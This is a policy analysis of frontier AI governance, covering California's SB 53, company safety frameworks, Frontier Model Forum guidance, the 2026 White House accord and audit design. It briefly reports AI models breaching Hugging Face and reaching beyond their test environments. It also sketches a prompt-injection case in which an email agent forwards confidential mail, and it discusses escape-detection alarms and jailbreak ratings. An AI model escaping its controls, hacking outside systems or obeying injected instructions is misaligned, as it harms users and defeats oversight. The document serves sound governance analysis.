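Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed a broader bill, SB 1047, and commissioned a study from a group led by the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, the Berkeley dean Jennifer Tour Chayes and Tino Cuéllar, then president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) recommended a "trust but verify" approach.

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a later Carnegie report whose lead writer was Scott Singer, explains the reasoning in more detail. It describes an "evidence dilemma" in which legislators who act early may entrench measures that do not work, while those who wait may leave the public exposed to serious harm. Because companies hold much of the technical expertise, the state trusts them to design their own precautions, requires them to disclose the evidence, and uses that evidence to write better rules later.

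The 2025 study concluded that independent verification was necessary because companies have an interest in what the evidence shows. It cited the tobacco industry, which distorted public understanding of its products despite the available evidence. The study also found that evidence of some of the worst risks, including AI helping novices with weapons, had grown in the few months since its draft.

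Senator Scott Wiener's *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* announced amendments in July 2025 that drew on these recommendations. According to another California Assembly analysis, three advocacy groups sponsored the bill and Anthropic supported it. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed it, while the California Chamber of Commerce and two technology associations wanted amendments. The state did not have to choose any safety practices, which probably made the bill easier to pass, but it also meant that SB 53 relied much more on trusting developers than on checking what they do.

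### Why companies might promise more, or less

Customers and journalists can easily compare the published frameworks, as Stelling and colleagues did, and a company that names no standards will look careless next to one that names six. The comparison could also help plaintiffs who rely on *The T. J. Hooper*, since SB 53 requires every large competitor to describe its precautions.

The penalty for failing to comply with the framework gives companies a reason to keep their commitments vague. A company that writes "outside experts will test every new model for at least 20 business days" breaks the law if the testers stop after 18, while a commitment that "we may seek outside input" is almost impossible to break. The act excuses a false statement if it was made in good faith and was reasonable in the circumstances, but it has no such exception for failing to comply with the framework.

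Suppose, using invented figures, that the firm promise would bring in $5 million a year from cautious customers, after the cost of the tests, and the vague sentence would bring in $2 million. The company releases ten models a year and expects to miss the 20 days on one of them. If the attorney general discovers one miss in five and wins the maximum penalty each time, the promise costs an expected $200,000 a year in penalties but earns $3 million more than the vague sentence. The penalty alone is too small to deter the company from making the promise.

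The risk of lawsuits might deter a company from making a specific promise. SB 53 preserves other legal remedies, so an injured person could show a jury the broken promise as evidence of carelessness. If that raised the yearly chance of losing a $1 billion suit by one percentage point, the promise would cost an expected $10 million a year, and the company's lawyers would prefer vague wording. But people could still compare the company unfavorably with a stricter rival.

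A company can also make a promise and withdraw it later. Anthropic argued in December 2025 that the law stops companies from quietly abandoning commitments. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, objected in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) that a company can drop a commitment by publishing an updated policy. Both are right, because the company has to explain the change in public, but the act sets no test for the explanation and gives the company 30 days after the change to provide it.

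### What the companies wrote

The companies have written very little on the duty to explain how they use standards. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* and the current framework from xAI (2026), which took effect on 30 June, each cover it in two sentences. Both are more specific about computer security.

| | OpenAI | xAI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI risk standards | ISO 42001 and NIST's AI Risk Management Framework | The same two |
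| How the company uses them | They "inform" its approach | It "references" them, evaluates them in annual reviews and integrates them into benchmarks and safeguards |
| Industry practice | METR's proposal for responsible scaling policies, and unnamed "industry best practices" | None in the passage on standards |
| Security standards | ISO 27001 and three related standards | NIST 800-171, Revision 3 |
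| Outside checks on security | ISO 27001 certification and SOC 2 Type II audits | SOC 2 Type II evaluations |

(A SOC 2 Type II audit examines whether a company's security controls worked over a period of months. NIST 800-171 lists controls for protecting sensitive government information on outside companies' systems.)

Neither passage on AI risk explains which parts of NIST's framework the company adopted, which it rejected, or what it does differently as a result, so readers can check almost nothing in them. It is also unclear what it would mean to integrate a management standard such as ISO 42001 into a benchmark, which is a set of test questions for a model. A more useful sentence might read: "As NIST suggests, we record every risk we decide not to measure, and we list those risks in each model's report." An outsider could check that claim by looking for the list.

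The security statements are better because the standards behind them are easier to audit. An auditor can withhold an ISO 27001 certificate, but nobody can show that a company's approach was not "informed" by a document. The difference isn't entirely due to subject, since auditors also certify companies under ISO 42001, a standard for managing AI. Anthropic obtained that certificate from an accredited firm, which is stronger evidence than its rivals' general references to the standard. But the certificate covers areas such as responsibilities, oversight and information for users, and doesn't limit how dangerous a model can be. Anthropic's public announcement of its Frontier Compliance Framework, which it wrote for SB 53, names no technical standard.

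xAI's wording became less specific within six months. The version that xAI (2025) published on the eve of the law also cited best practices from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, and gave red-teaming protocols as an example. It mentioned aligning a benchmark of dangerous knowledge with the consensus among biosecurity experts. Both details are missing from the same passage in the June version. Legal caution would explain the deletions, but so would ordinary editing.

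The June version also contains two consecutive sentences, totaling 53 words, that are identical to two in OpenAI's framework from the previous month. They describe how the company judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable, partly by reviewing "the risk tiers for each systemic risk category". OpenAI's framework sets out three tiers each for cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control. xAI's chapter on risk management mentions the tiers but does not set any out. xAI may have copied the sentences, or both companies may have taken them from a common source. Either way, a company can evidently reuse published wording without adopting the practice it describes.

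The EU code seems to have influenced these documents more than any of the standards they name. xAI cites the code's safety chapter for the four kinds of risk xAI assesses, and its steps for analysing a risk closely follow the code. OpenAI uses one document for both California's law and the code. The code is more specific than SB 53 about what a developer should write, since SB 53 only lists the topics to cover.

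The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that Google DeepMind, Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI had all published fuller frameworks as American and European deadlines approached. But it judged that the frameworks had "weak teeth", since they sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, truly independent audits and clear decision-making authority. This fits the companies' incentives fairly well, because they can publish more material for comparison without making many more promises that they could break.

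### One document for the law and another for ambition

OpenAI and Anthropic each keep two sets of commitments. Anthropic uses its Frontier Compliance Framework to meet legal requirements, and its Responsible Scaling Policy remains a voluntary statement of what the company thinks best practice should be. OpenAI published its governance framework to meet "baseline legal requirements" on 28 May 2026, five months after SB 53 took effect, and kept its Preparedness Framework.

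Companies have ordinary reasons to keep the documents separate, since the laws define risks in their own way and a company may want to study a danger that no law mentions. But separating them also lets a company put its firmest promises where it thinks they carry the least legal risk. OpenAI's legal document says that the company "may solicit and obtain input from external experts", although the use of outside assessors is one of the ten subjects in the act. It is much firmer elsewhere. For example, it rules out deployment while the remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels.

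The separation may not work as well as the companies hope. SB 53 defines a framework broadly, as documented protocols to manage, assess and mitigate catastrophic risks, and a voluntary policy could easily fit that description. OpenAI writes that its two documents "together describe" its practices. The attorney general could therefore argue that the company must comply with both. Even if a court disagreed, the ban on false statements would still cover anything a developer says anywhere about how it manages catastrophic risk.

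### How detailed a framework should be

Ziosi and colleagues treat the level of detail in frameworks as one of the early choices that will shape how California manages AI risks for years. They say the law is meant to produce evidence that others can verify, which implies that a framework is detailed enough if someone outside the company could establish that the company had broken it. An outsider could do this for a commitment to "ISO 27001 certification" but not for a framework described as "informed by ISO 42001".

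Requiring much more detail has drawbacks. A detailed method can be out of date within months, and a full description of how a company guards its model weights would help a thief. SB 53 addresses the security risk by letting companies redact security details and trade secrets, provided they explain the redaction and keep the full text for five years.

Companies could put more of the detail in the reports they publish with each new model. Large developers must use these reports to summarise their risk assessments, the results, how much outsiders were involved, and what else they did to follow their frameworks. They could easily add which parts of which standards they used. Reporting on finished work is safer for a company than making a promise, because the company knows what it did and the good-faith exception covers honest mistakes. California could ask for this information without choosing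 any standards itself.

### Who checks

ARI mainly criticizes SB 53 for lacking a systematic check on compliance. The state has to rely on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's own suspicions, so ARI expected enforcement only in fairly egregious cases. Ziosi and colleagues, by contrast, say the approach empowers government bodies to verify companies' claims. The text of the act supports ARI, because it provides for no audits or routine inspections, although the state's Office of Emergency Services receives incident reports and summaries of the risks from companies' internal use of models.

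Whistleblowers therefore have an important role, but late amendments narrowed their protections, according to *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025). The new protections cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who works on a model's coding skills and notices that the company skipped a promised test would probably have to rely on California's general whistleblower law instead.

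SB 53 also did not apply to the first widely reported incident, in which OpenAI disclosed that its models had breached Hugging Face, according to Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*. Wiener called that a mistake. The gap is probably due to the law's definition of a critical safety incident, which includes loss of control over a model only if it causes death or bodily injury, and a model deceiving its developer only if this materially increases catastrophic risk.

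An incident that a company doesn't have to report could still show that the company broke its own framework. OpenAI's document describes its models as running in sandboxes with "restricted egress by default", meaning limits on outgoing connections. If that text already applied at the time of the breach, the attorney general could ask whether OpenAI had followed it. OpenAI could argue that "by default" allows exceptions.

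From 1 January 2027, the state's Office of Emergency Services must publish an annual anonymized report on the incidents it has reviewed, and the attorney general must publish one on whistleblower reports. By the same date, the Department of Technology must recommend whether to change which models and developers the law covers.

SB 53 gives official guidance a firm legal effect in one area, incident reporting. The Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document that is at least as strict as California's rules. A developer that chooses to follow the designated document counts as complying with California's reporting duties, but violates the act if it fails to meet the document's requirements. The state could take the same approach to frameworks if it found or wrote a strict enough document.

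### The move towards minimum standards

ARI also objects that even perfect verification would only confirm that a company had kept its promises, however weak those promises were. Newsom similarly conceded that the bill "does a little, not enough".

Governor Newsom's administration now wants California, rather than the companies, to write baseline standards for all AI developers. Under the recommendations in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, November 2026), independent testers would check models throughout training, development and deployment, and the state could order an emergency shutdown. Newsom has already signed two bills that prepare for this. SB 813 creates a framework for independent verification organisations, and AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence.

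Legislators introduced the first bills for the new session on 7 December. In *RTFB*, a commentary on two of them, Mowshowitz (2026) supports AB 1 because it would bring SB 53 "closer to what it should have been in the first place". The other, SB 27, is much more aggressive and would limit the computing power that companies can devote to AI research. White reports in *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills* that Attorney General Rob Bonta appeared with SB 27's author to promote the new proposals. Bonta's interest also matters for SB 53, because only the Attorney General can enforce its penalties.

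Baseline standards would remove developers' incentive to promise less than the baseline requires. But the state would then have to choose safety practices itself, which it avoided doing in 2025.

### New York, Illinois and Congress

Newsom described SB 53 as a blueprint for other states when he signed it, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. New York and Illinois have since passed frontier AI laws. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. It supports starting with mandatory transparency because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can follow.

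New York's legislature originally went further with the RAISE Act, which it passed in 2025. As ARI described it that November, the bill required reasonable safety protocols and barred companies from releasing models that posed unreasonable catastrophic risks. That would have added a standard of care to the duty to publish. But after all three states had acted, ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* found that no existing law required a developer's safety practices to be adequate to the risks. New York and Illinois therefore left California's approach largely unchanged on this central point.

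Illinois legislators also introduced a bill in 2025 that included third-party audits. Audits would help with verification, but where companies write their own commitments, an auditor can only check whether a company kept the promises it chose to make.

CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which covers state and international proposals up to June 2026, found that the strictest state bills had failed, while modest ones that mirror industry practice had become law. Companies can accept those laws. In *Advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, OpenAI's head of global affairs, Lehane, welcomes the three states' legislation as a step towards a common baseline and a national standard.

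A national standard could replace the state laws. SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts, or overrides, it. According to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026), a bipartisan discussion draft called the Great American AI Act would, for three years after enactment, preempt state and local laws that specifically regulate AI model development. Nobody had formally introduced it by early December 2026, so the state laws still stood.

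ARI argues that Congress should displace state laws only if it enacts mandatory standards, independent checks and real penalties, and then only within narrow limits. It also opposes any safe harbour for companies that comply with the federal rules. If Congress instead copied SB 53 and blocked stricter state laws, developers would still have to explain which standards they use, but California could not add the minimum standards it now wants. OpenAI would need most of its current document whatever Congress does, because the same text is its public summary under the EU code.

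## Guidance written by companies, and the White House accord

California requires large frontier developers to explain how they use "industry-consensus best practices" but has not named any document that contains such practices. The most likely publisher of such a document is the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in July 2023. Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024.

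### How the Forum writes its guidance

Member companies fund the Frontier Model Forum, and a board of their representatives oversees it, according to the Forum's *Our mission*. The Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) lists six board members, four of whom have "policy" or "affairs" in their job titles. The Forum's operating revenue for 2025 was only $3 million, so it probably depends on its members' staff for much of the technical work.

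The Frontier Model Forum's *Membership* page lists fairly demanding entry requirements. A company must be able to build or deploy frontier models at scale, publicly acknowledge their risks, and disclose how it evaluates and reduces those risks. It must also have a safety review that can delay or suspend a release, and support the Forum financially for at least three years.

The Frontier Model Forum's process for producing guidance varies slightly by subject. For biology, it holds bi-monthly meetings of experts from inside and outside the companies, which informed three of its briefs. For computer security, it starts with members' publications and discussions with their security staff, then adds outsiders' comments "where possible". Experts review all material on cyberattacks before publication because it could help attackers, according to the Forum's *AI-Cyber Workstream*.

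The Frontier Model Forum's *Publications* page lists 18 issue briefs and five longer technical reports published by the end of July 2026. The technical reports mostly explain how to carry out parts of a safety framework, such as testing for dangerous abilities or working with outside assessors. Eight of the 18 briefs have "preliminary", "emerging" or "early" in their titles.

Members also share unpublished information under an agreement they signed in March 2025. It covers jailbreaks (reproducible techniques for getting round a model's safeguards) and other flaws, attempts to break into or tamper with models, and dangerous abilities. The Frontier Model Forum's February 2026 update, *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, reports that members had exchanged collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. The Forum had also used the agreement to develop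 test data and practice documents on how models should respond to "dual-use" prompts, which either a researcher or an attacker might send.

A smaller developer would probably find those practice documents more useful than most of the published briefs. There is a good reason for secrecy, since attackers could use a collection of prompts that defeat safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* divides biological test results into those for the public, those for trusted experts and those that stay private, and it calls for high confidence before information moves to a wider circle. But a company can't follow guidance it hasn't seen, and a jury can't easily hold it to a custom that six competitors keep to themselves. The Forum plans to try sharing with other frontier companies.

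### One brief against the list

The Frontier Model Forum published *Foundational Security Practices* in July 2024. It should be among the easier briefs to make specific, because computer security is a mature subject with many established standards. The table compares it with the eight things that clear guidance must specify.

| What the guidance has to settle | What the Forum provides | Settled? |
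| --- | --- | --- |
| Who is covered | "Frontier AI firms", undefined, with a warning that the advice may not suit all of them | Partly |
| The action required | 29 items, including encrypting model weights, paying outsiders who report flaws, and watching for disloyal or careless staff | Mostly |
| The level that suffices | At least two administrators for critical tasks, and a minimum version of one encryption protocol; elsewhere, words such as "robust" and "appropriate" | Rarely |
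| The evidence to keep | Logs of users' actions and current access records, with no retention period | Partly |
| Worked examples | None | No |
| Permitted alternatives | A few choices of method, but no test for judging a substitute | Partly |
| The legal effect | None stated | No |
| The date for revision | None, though the Forum promised more detailed briefs | No |

The brief is a decent checklist for catching measures a company has forgotten, but it gives little help with deciding how much is enough. For example, the Forum recommends giving each user only the access necessary for the job. A company that lets 12 engineers copy its model weights can claim to do this, and so can one that lets 300, if it believes all 300 need to. The Forum also doesn't specify an attacker to defend against, whereas the EU code, written a year later, specifies the attacking team's size and budget, so a developer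 can hire a similar team and see whether it gets in.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents*, published in June 2026, is more tentative. It mostly describes what "some developers" do and ends with open research questions. However, it includes one rule that is easy to check without any number, which is never to give one agent all three of these abilities: reading private data, taking in material from strangers, and communicating with the outside world. An agent with all three is especially dangerous. An email agent, for example, might open a stranger's message and follow hidden instructions in it to forward the owner's confidential emails to the attacker. Anyone with access to the agent's settings could tell whether a company follows the rule, but the Forum presents it only as a possible measure for riskier uses and advises companies to weigh it against convenience.

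The Forum has a better plan for reviewing its newest document, a scale for rating how dangerous a cyber jailbreak is. Under the Frontier Model Forum's *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats*, assessors score how much extra ability the jailbreak provides, how broad that ability is, how easy the jailbreak is to use, and how easy it is to discover. Experts at member companies helped write the first version. Outsiders can comment until 21 December 2026, and the Forum will review the comments "in consultation with our members". It also intends to check whether different assessors reach similar ratings and whether the ratings match real differences in risk. If they don't, the companies will have reason to fix the scale before anyone relies on it.

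### Documents from single companies

Some companies publish guidance on their own. In September 2026, OpenAI issued guidelines for documenting the safety of training runs, in which a developer builds a model. The guidelines have no legal force. A month later, the UK's AI Security Institute warned about dangers during training.

Microsoft released a draft "Humanist AI Code of Conduct" the same month. The 37-page draft covers alignment (getting AI systems to act as people intend) and human control over superintelligence, according to *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (Revell, 2026). Microsoft intends it to guide model development from 2027, so it is too early to check whether the company follows it.

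### The 2023 promises to the White House

Governments have also obtained safety promises from companies and left them to supply the details, as they did at Seoul. In July 2023 seven companies made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden White House, including red-teaming, protecting model weights and rewarding outsiders who report flaws. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. The British government drew most of its list from these commitments.

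The White House did not set up a way to check whether the companies kept their commitments. Wang, Huang and colleagues (*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, 2025) tried to find out from what the companies had disclosed by the end of 2024. They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the White House's wording. A company got a point only if its own public documents showed that it had met the indicator. Leaks, press reports and outside analyses did not count. Two of the researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 76%, and the whole team settled the rest.

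The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 77%, while Apple scored lowest with 13%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum took the top six places and averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the other ten companies. The Forum's guidance did not necessarily cause the difference, because the Forum admits only companies that have already published how they handle risks, and its members are among the largest developers.

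Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, where 11 of the 16 got zero. Wang and colleagues give the average as 17% in one place and 22.9% in another, but only 17% is possible. The three indicators were worth one point each, so the 16 companies could have earned 48 points in total. The five that scored above zero all fell short of full marks, so together they earned at most ten points, or 21%.

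Some of those zeros aren't very informative, because several signatories do little model development and have few weights to protect. The result for insider-threat detection programmes is more informative. The Forum recommended such programmes in its July 2024 brief, but five months later Anthropic was the only company whose public documents showed that it had one. The other members may have kept theirs private for security reasons, but Anthropic evidently thought it safe to mention its own.

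The scores are too harsh in some ways and too generous in others. The companies had not promised to publish anything except under the commitment on public reporting, so a company that scored zero on another commitment may have done good work without publishing it. Companies that made no audio or images received credit for labelling them, which helped raise the average for that commitment to 92%. Meta received a point for protecting children because it works with two child-safety organisations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse.

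Vague wording was a major problem for the scorers. For example, the companies had committed "generally to empowering trust and safety teams", but the White House never specified what would count. Wang and colleagues had to invent a test. To pass, a company had to name such a team, and its documents had to show that the team had adequate resources or the authority to act. Only Google and Inflection passed, but another researcher could reasonably have chosen a test that every company passed. Wang and colleagues therefore recommend that future commitments specify what evidence would show completion, and suggest that companies publish a progress report after six months.

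### The accord of September 2026

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI (which the White House now lists under SpaceX) and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the administration's name for AI. Three of the companies had recently disclosed incidents in which their models reached beyond their test environments. The accord consists of a page of text and a page of signatures. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) sets out the accord's four layers of control. The accord originally had no deadlines. The companies agreed on deadlines with the government's AI task force on 3 December, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026).

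| Layer | Its job | What the companies agreed in December |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Internal controls | Monitor models' abilities and alignment during training and use, and stop them from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways | Announce a timetable by 31 December 2026 and have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027 |
| Internal team | Check that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems | Form the team by 31 December 2026 |
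| Outside auditor or evaluator | Assess independently whether the controls work | Hire one by 31 December 2026 |
| Independent board committee | Receive reports from everyone above and see that the company fixes problems | "Aim" to meet by 31 January 2027 |

The accord makes one important improvement on the 2023 commitments by including people whose job is to check on the companies. It also sets dates, so by February anyone should be able to ask each company who its auditor is.

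Under the accord, the six signatory companies meet regularly to establish standards and best practices for AI safety. In December they committed to "minimum internal standards for internal controls", a White House phrase quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The word "internal" suggests that each company may have its own standards. It remains unclear whether the six will agree on a common minimum, how strict it will be, and whether they will publish it. The Frontier Model Forum would be an obvious place to draft one, but its membership at the end of 2025 only partly overlapped with the signatories. It included Amazon and Microsoft, which did not sign the accord, but not the signatories Nvidia and xAI.

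Less is known about the audits. Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. It is also unclear who qualifies as an auditor, how much each company has to show them, whether their findings will be public, and what happens to a company that fails. The order of the deadlines is a little odd too, since the companies hire auditors a month before the minimum standards are due. This could work well if the auditors help shape the standards, or at least point out which parts they couldn't check. It could also mean that companies choose their auditors before deciding what the audits cover.

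The accord creates no new legal duty. Trump called it "morally binding", and its text leaves open the possibility that the measures will later become law. The signatories seem to see it differently from the White House. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Trump has also said he is considering a ten-person board to police AI safety, according to *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026). The task force adopted its charter in October (Gold, 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*).

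The accord could still matter in court. If six leading companies monitor their models during training, a competitor that doesn't will have trouble arguing that the precaution is impractical. A signatory that falsely claims to have the controls could also violate California's ban on false statements about catastrophic risk.

### What an auditor needs before giving a verdict

Suppose one of the controls is an alarm that alerts staff whenever a model tries to leave its test environment. An auditor stages 200 escape attempts, and the alarm catches 188 of them, or 94%. (The figures are invented.) The accord requires the auditor to assess whether the control works, but that depends on the company's minimum standard. The alarm passes if the minimum is 80% and fails if it is 99%.

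An auditor can't tell from only 200 attempts whether the alarm meets a 95% standard, because the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 90% to 97%. The standard therefore also has to specify how many attempts to make or how certain the auditor must be. It should specify how difficult the attempts are, since an alarm may catch every clumsy escape and miss all the clever ones. It should also cover how people respond to the alarm, because it does little good if nobody responds for hours.

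*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) divides an auditor's work into verifying a company's claims and evaluating its systems and practices against relevant standards. An auditor can do the first part without an outside standard. If a company claims its alarm runs on every training computer, for example, the auditor can check the computers. For the second part, the paper proposes that auditors use the company's own policies, applicable regulations, and industry best practices.

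At present, the standards in these three sources tend to come from the companies themselves. Developers write their own policies, and the EU code and California's law leave them to set their own limits. The Forum's security brief advises companies to check their controls against "industry best practices", but an auditor might have turned to the brief to learn what those practices are. An auditor hired under the accord may therefore be able to report with confidence that a company met its own standards, but have very little basis for judging whether they were high enough.

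Brundage and colleagues say auditors also need access to model internals, training processes, records of how the company allocates computing power, governance records and staff interviews. They want audits to cover the whole company because harm can come from models used only internally. They propose four assurance levels so that readers know how much an audit proves. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the highest, they could rule out any significant deception by the company. The lowest level corresponds to the best current practice, and Brundage and colleagues recommend the next one up as a near-term goal for the leading developers. The top two are not yet feasible. If the six signatories' auditors don't state their level, readers may not be able to tell whether an auditor who found no problems spent a month inside the company or only read its documents.

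A verdict also needs an expiry condition. If the company retrains its model the week after the 200 attempts, the new version may find ways out that the old one didn't. Brundage and colleagues want each finding to include its assumptions and to lapse automatically once they no longer hold.

Auditors' independence is harder to write into a standard, because a company that chooses and pays its auditor can choose a lenient one next year. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage and colleagues suggest disclosing financial ties, using standard contract terms to stop companies from shopping around for an easier audit, and requiring a waiting period before people move between auditors and developers. They also recommend an "auditor of auditors", like the American board that oversees the accountants who audit public companies, with the government giving final approval to its standards. Several of the 48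 people who wrote the paper work for organisations that already assess AI systems, so they have some interest in the demand for audits. But the accord's signatories have already agreed to hire auditors, and the recommendations would mostly make it harder for those auditors to do poor work.

### Should the companies be writing this?

The best argument for letting companies write guidance is that they know things nobody else does. The jailbreak scale is a good example. Member companies see attacks on their own models, and their agreement lets them share what they learn with competitors. An outside committee would have known much less about which jailbreaks people use or how quickly one spreads, though it could have designed a scale with the same four categories.

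Companies can also produce guidance quickly. The Forum published its brief on securing AI agents in June 2026, a month before an international network of government institutes completed its first guidance on testing, which did not cover agents. The accord's signatories have given themselves four months to turn a one-page promise into minimum standards. The EU code took nine months to draft, though it is far more detailed.

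Speed is less impressive if the resulting standard is low. The Forum aims to document "consensus approaches", and a consensus can hardly include a precaution that one of the six members refuses to take. As a result, the security brief contains little that a large technology company would find burdensome. This may be partly due to antitrust law, which makes competitors wary of agreeing to anything that would slow their products down. However, a company that already spends heavily on safety would have reason to favour a stricter common standard, because its rivals would have to spend more. The EU drafters consulted many of the same companies and still specified an attacker, which suggests that it matters who has the final say.

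The conflict of interest can also keep a company from acting on what it knows. According to Basu, the New York Times reported on the day of the signing that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If that is right, some of OpenAI's staff had seen the danger, and people with other priorities overruled them. The same could happen when a company sets its minimum standards. Critics of the chemical industry's self-regulation raised similar doubts.

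Companies seem much better placed to describe attacks, design tests and propose controls than to decide how much risk the public should accept. Developers could maintain the jailbreak scale, while a regulator or another body that they don't fund decides which rating obliges a company to restrict its model until it has fixed the problem. The accord currently leaves both jobs to the companies.

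## Collections of example practices

A company that has to write its own minimum standards, as the accord's signatories do, can start with a best-practice collection, which gathers examples of what other companies have done. Unlike guidelines, these collections leave the reader to judge whether any of the examples is good enough.

Partnership on AI, which works with companies, academics and civil society groups, publishes a typical guideline called *Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment*. A developer chooses one of three types of model and one of four types of release, and gets a list of recommended practices. For a company that wants to publish the weights of a model that composes music, the list includes testing for security weaknesses, publishing a "key ingredient list" that can cover the training data and computing power, and paying data workers more than the local living wage.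 Partnership on AI suggests these practices as the minimum and, for this kind of model, treats monitoring public feedback after release as an extra.

A collection might instead show the company what eight other developers of music models did. The company would have to decide for itself whether any of them had done enough and whether its own situation was similar, but it would see working examples, often in more detail than a guideline provides. Collections are also easier to produce than guidelines because the publisher doesn't have to decide how much care is enough. For the same reason, mediocre examples are easily included.

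### Who gets in

METR chooses the documents for *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* itself, while the European Commission asks organisations to describe their own work for its repository on AI literacy. AI literacy is the knowledge that staff need to use AI systems sensibly and recognise their risks. The Commission describes how it gathered the entries in *AI talent, skills and literacy*.

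| | METR's comparison | The Commission's repository |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Contents | Passages from 12 companies' safety frameworks | More than 40 training schemes and similar practices |
| Last known update | December 2025 | November 2025 |
| Who may submit | Nobody needs to, since METR works from published policies | At first only members of the AI Pact, a group that made voluntary pledges; from April 2025, any organisation |
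| What the publisher checks | Whether each policy contains nine common elements | Whether an entry meets "minimum criteria of transparency and reliability" |
| Who decides | METR | The EU AI Office |
| How entries leave | METR cites some companies' newer policies in place of old ones | No procedure in the call for entries |
| Disclaimer | Policies differ, some substantially, despite what they share | Publication is not endorsement or evaluation, and copying an entry does not automatically give a presumption of compliance |

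Two other collections cover tools and methods. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a catalogue of tools and metrics for trustworthy AI, which includes software for detecting bias and procedures for managing risk. The UK government's portfolio of AI assurance techniques contains case studies in which organisations describe how they checked an AI system. Both accept outside submissions, so the organisation describing a tool may also be selling it, and neither the OECD nor the UK government endorses what it lists. A developer that needs to measure bias would probably still get more from either collection than from METR's comparison, because it can try out the tools described.

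The disclaimers are reasonable, since none of these publishers has tested whether the practices work, but they leave the reader with very little assurance. The Commission's minimum criteria should keep out anonymous or obviously unreliable entries, but not an ineffective training course.

### One entry in the Commission's repository

The European Commission's *Living repository to foster learning and exchange on AI literacy* (2025) announced a collection of AI literacy practices on 4 February, two days after the literacy duty in Article 4 of the AI Act took effect. The AI Office sent its first survey to AI Pact members between December 2024 and February 2025. The April edition, the EU AI Office's *Living Repository of AI Literacy Practices* (2025), had 28 entries, of which 14 described practices as fully implemented, 13 as partly rolled out and one as planned. Nineteen entries came from organisations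 with at least 250 employees.

The first entry alphabetically is from AI & Partners, a small Dutch technology company. The survey covered which AI systems the company provided or used, whom it trained, and how the training accounted for people's knowledge and the setting in which they used AI. It also covered results, remaining problems and plans.

AI & Partners first described at length its AI scanner, a tool that helps organisations find the AI systems they use and classify them under the AI Act. It then described its training, in which managers learn about the opportunities and risks of AI, technical teams study subjects such as algorithm design, and the human resources team learns about fairness in recruitment. Front-line staff get a basic course on their rights and obligations. Employees can learn through self-paced modules, workshops or exercises based on realistic scenarios.

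AI & Partners called the effect on people's knowledge "substantial" and said it monitored this through assessments, feedback and engagement data. It described which subjects it taught and to whom, but gave no scores, number of participants or hours of training. A reader who wanted to copy the scheme could not tell how long to spend on the subjects or how much people had learned.

The AI Office checked the entry against its minimum criteria and published it under "fully implemented". The European Digital Innovation Hubs Network's *New survey to gather practices for the AI literacy living repository* (2025) then invited more entries, especially from smaller companies and public bodies. The network's *Updated Repository of AI Literacy Practices* (2025) announced the expanded version on 19 November. Each practice now has its own page, and visitors can filter by type of organisation or practice,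 according to the European Commission's *Revamped repository of AI literacy practices* (2025).

Copying the AI & Partners scheme would not give a hospital a presumption of compliance with Article 4. When the AI Office collected the entry, Article 4 required a "sufficient" level of literacy, taking into account the staff's knowledge, the context, and the people on whom they used the AI. A course that is enough for a small technology company's office staff may be dangerously inadequate for nurses whose software ranks patients by urgency. The AI Office had not judged whether the course was sufficient even for AI & Partners. National market surveillance authorities enforce Article 4, so the AI Office could not easily promise that the course would satisfy them.

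The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) has since weakened this duty by amending Article 4. According to its preamble, a strict obligation did not suit every kind of organisation and created extra work, particularly for smaller businesses. Since 27 July 2026, organisations have only had to take measures that support their staff's literacy, without guaranteeing a particular level, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). The law firm expects them to document their training but not to certify each person's competence.

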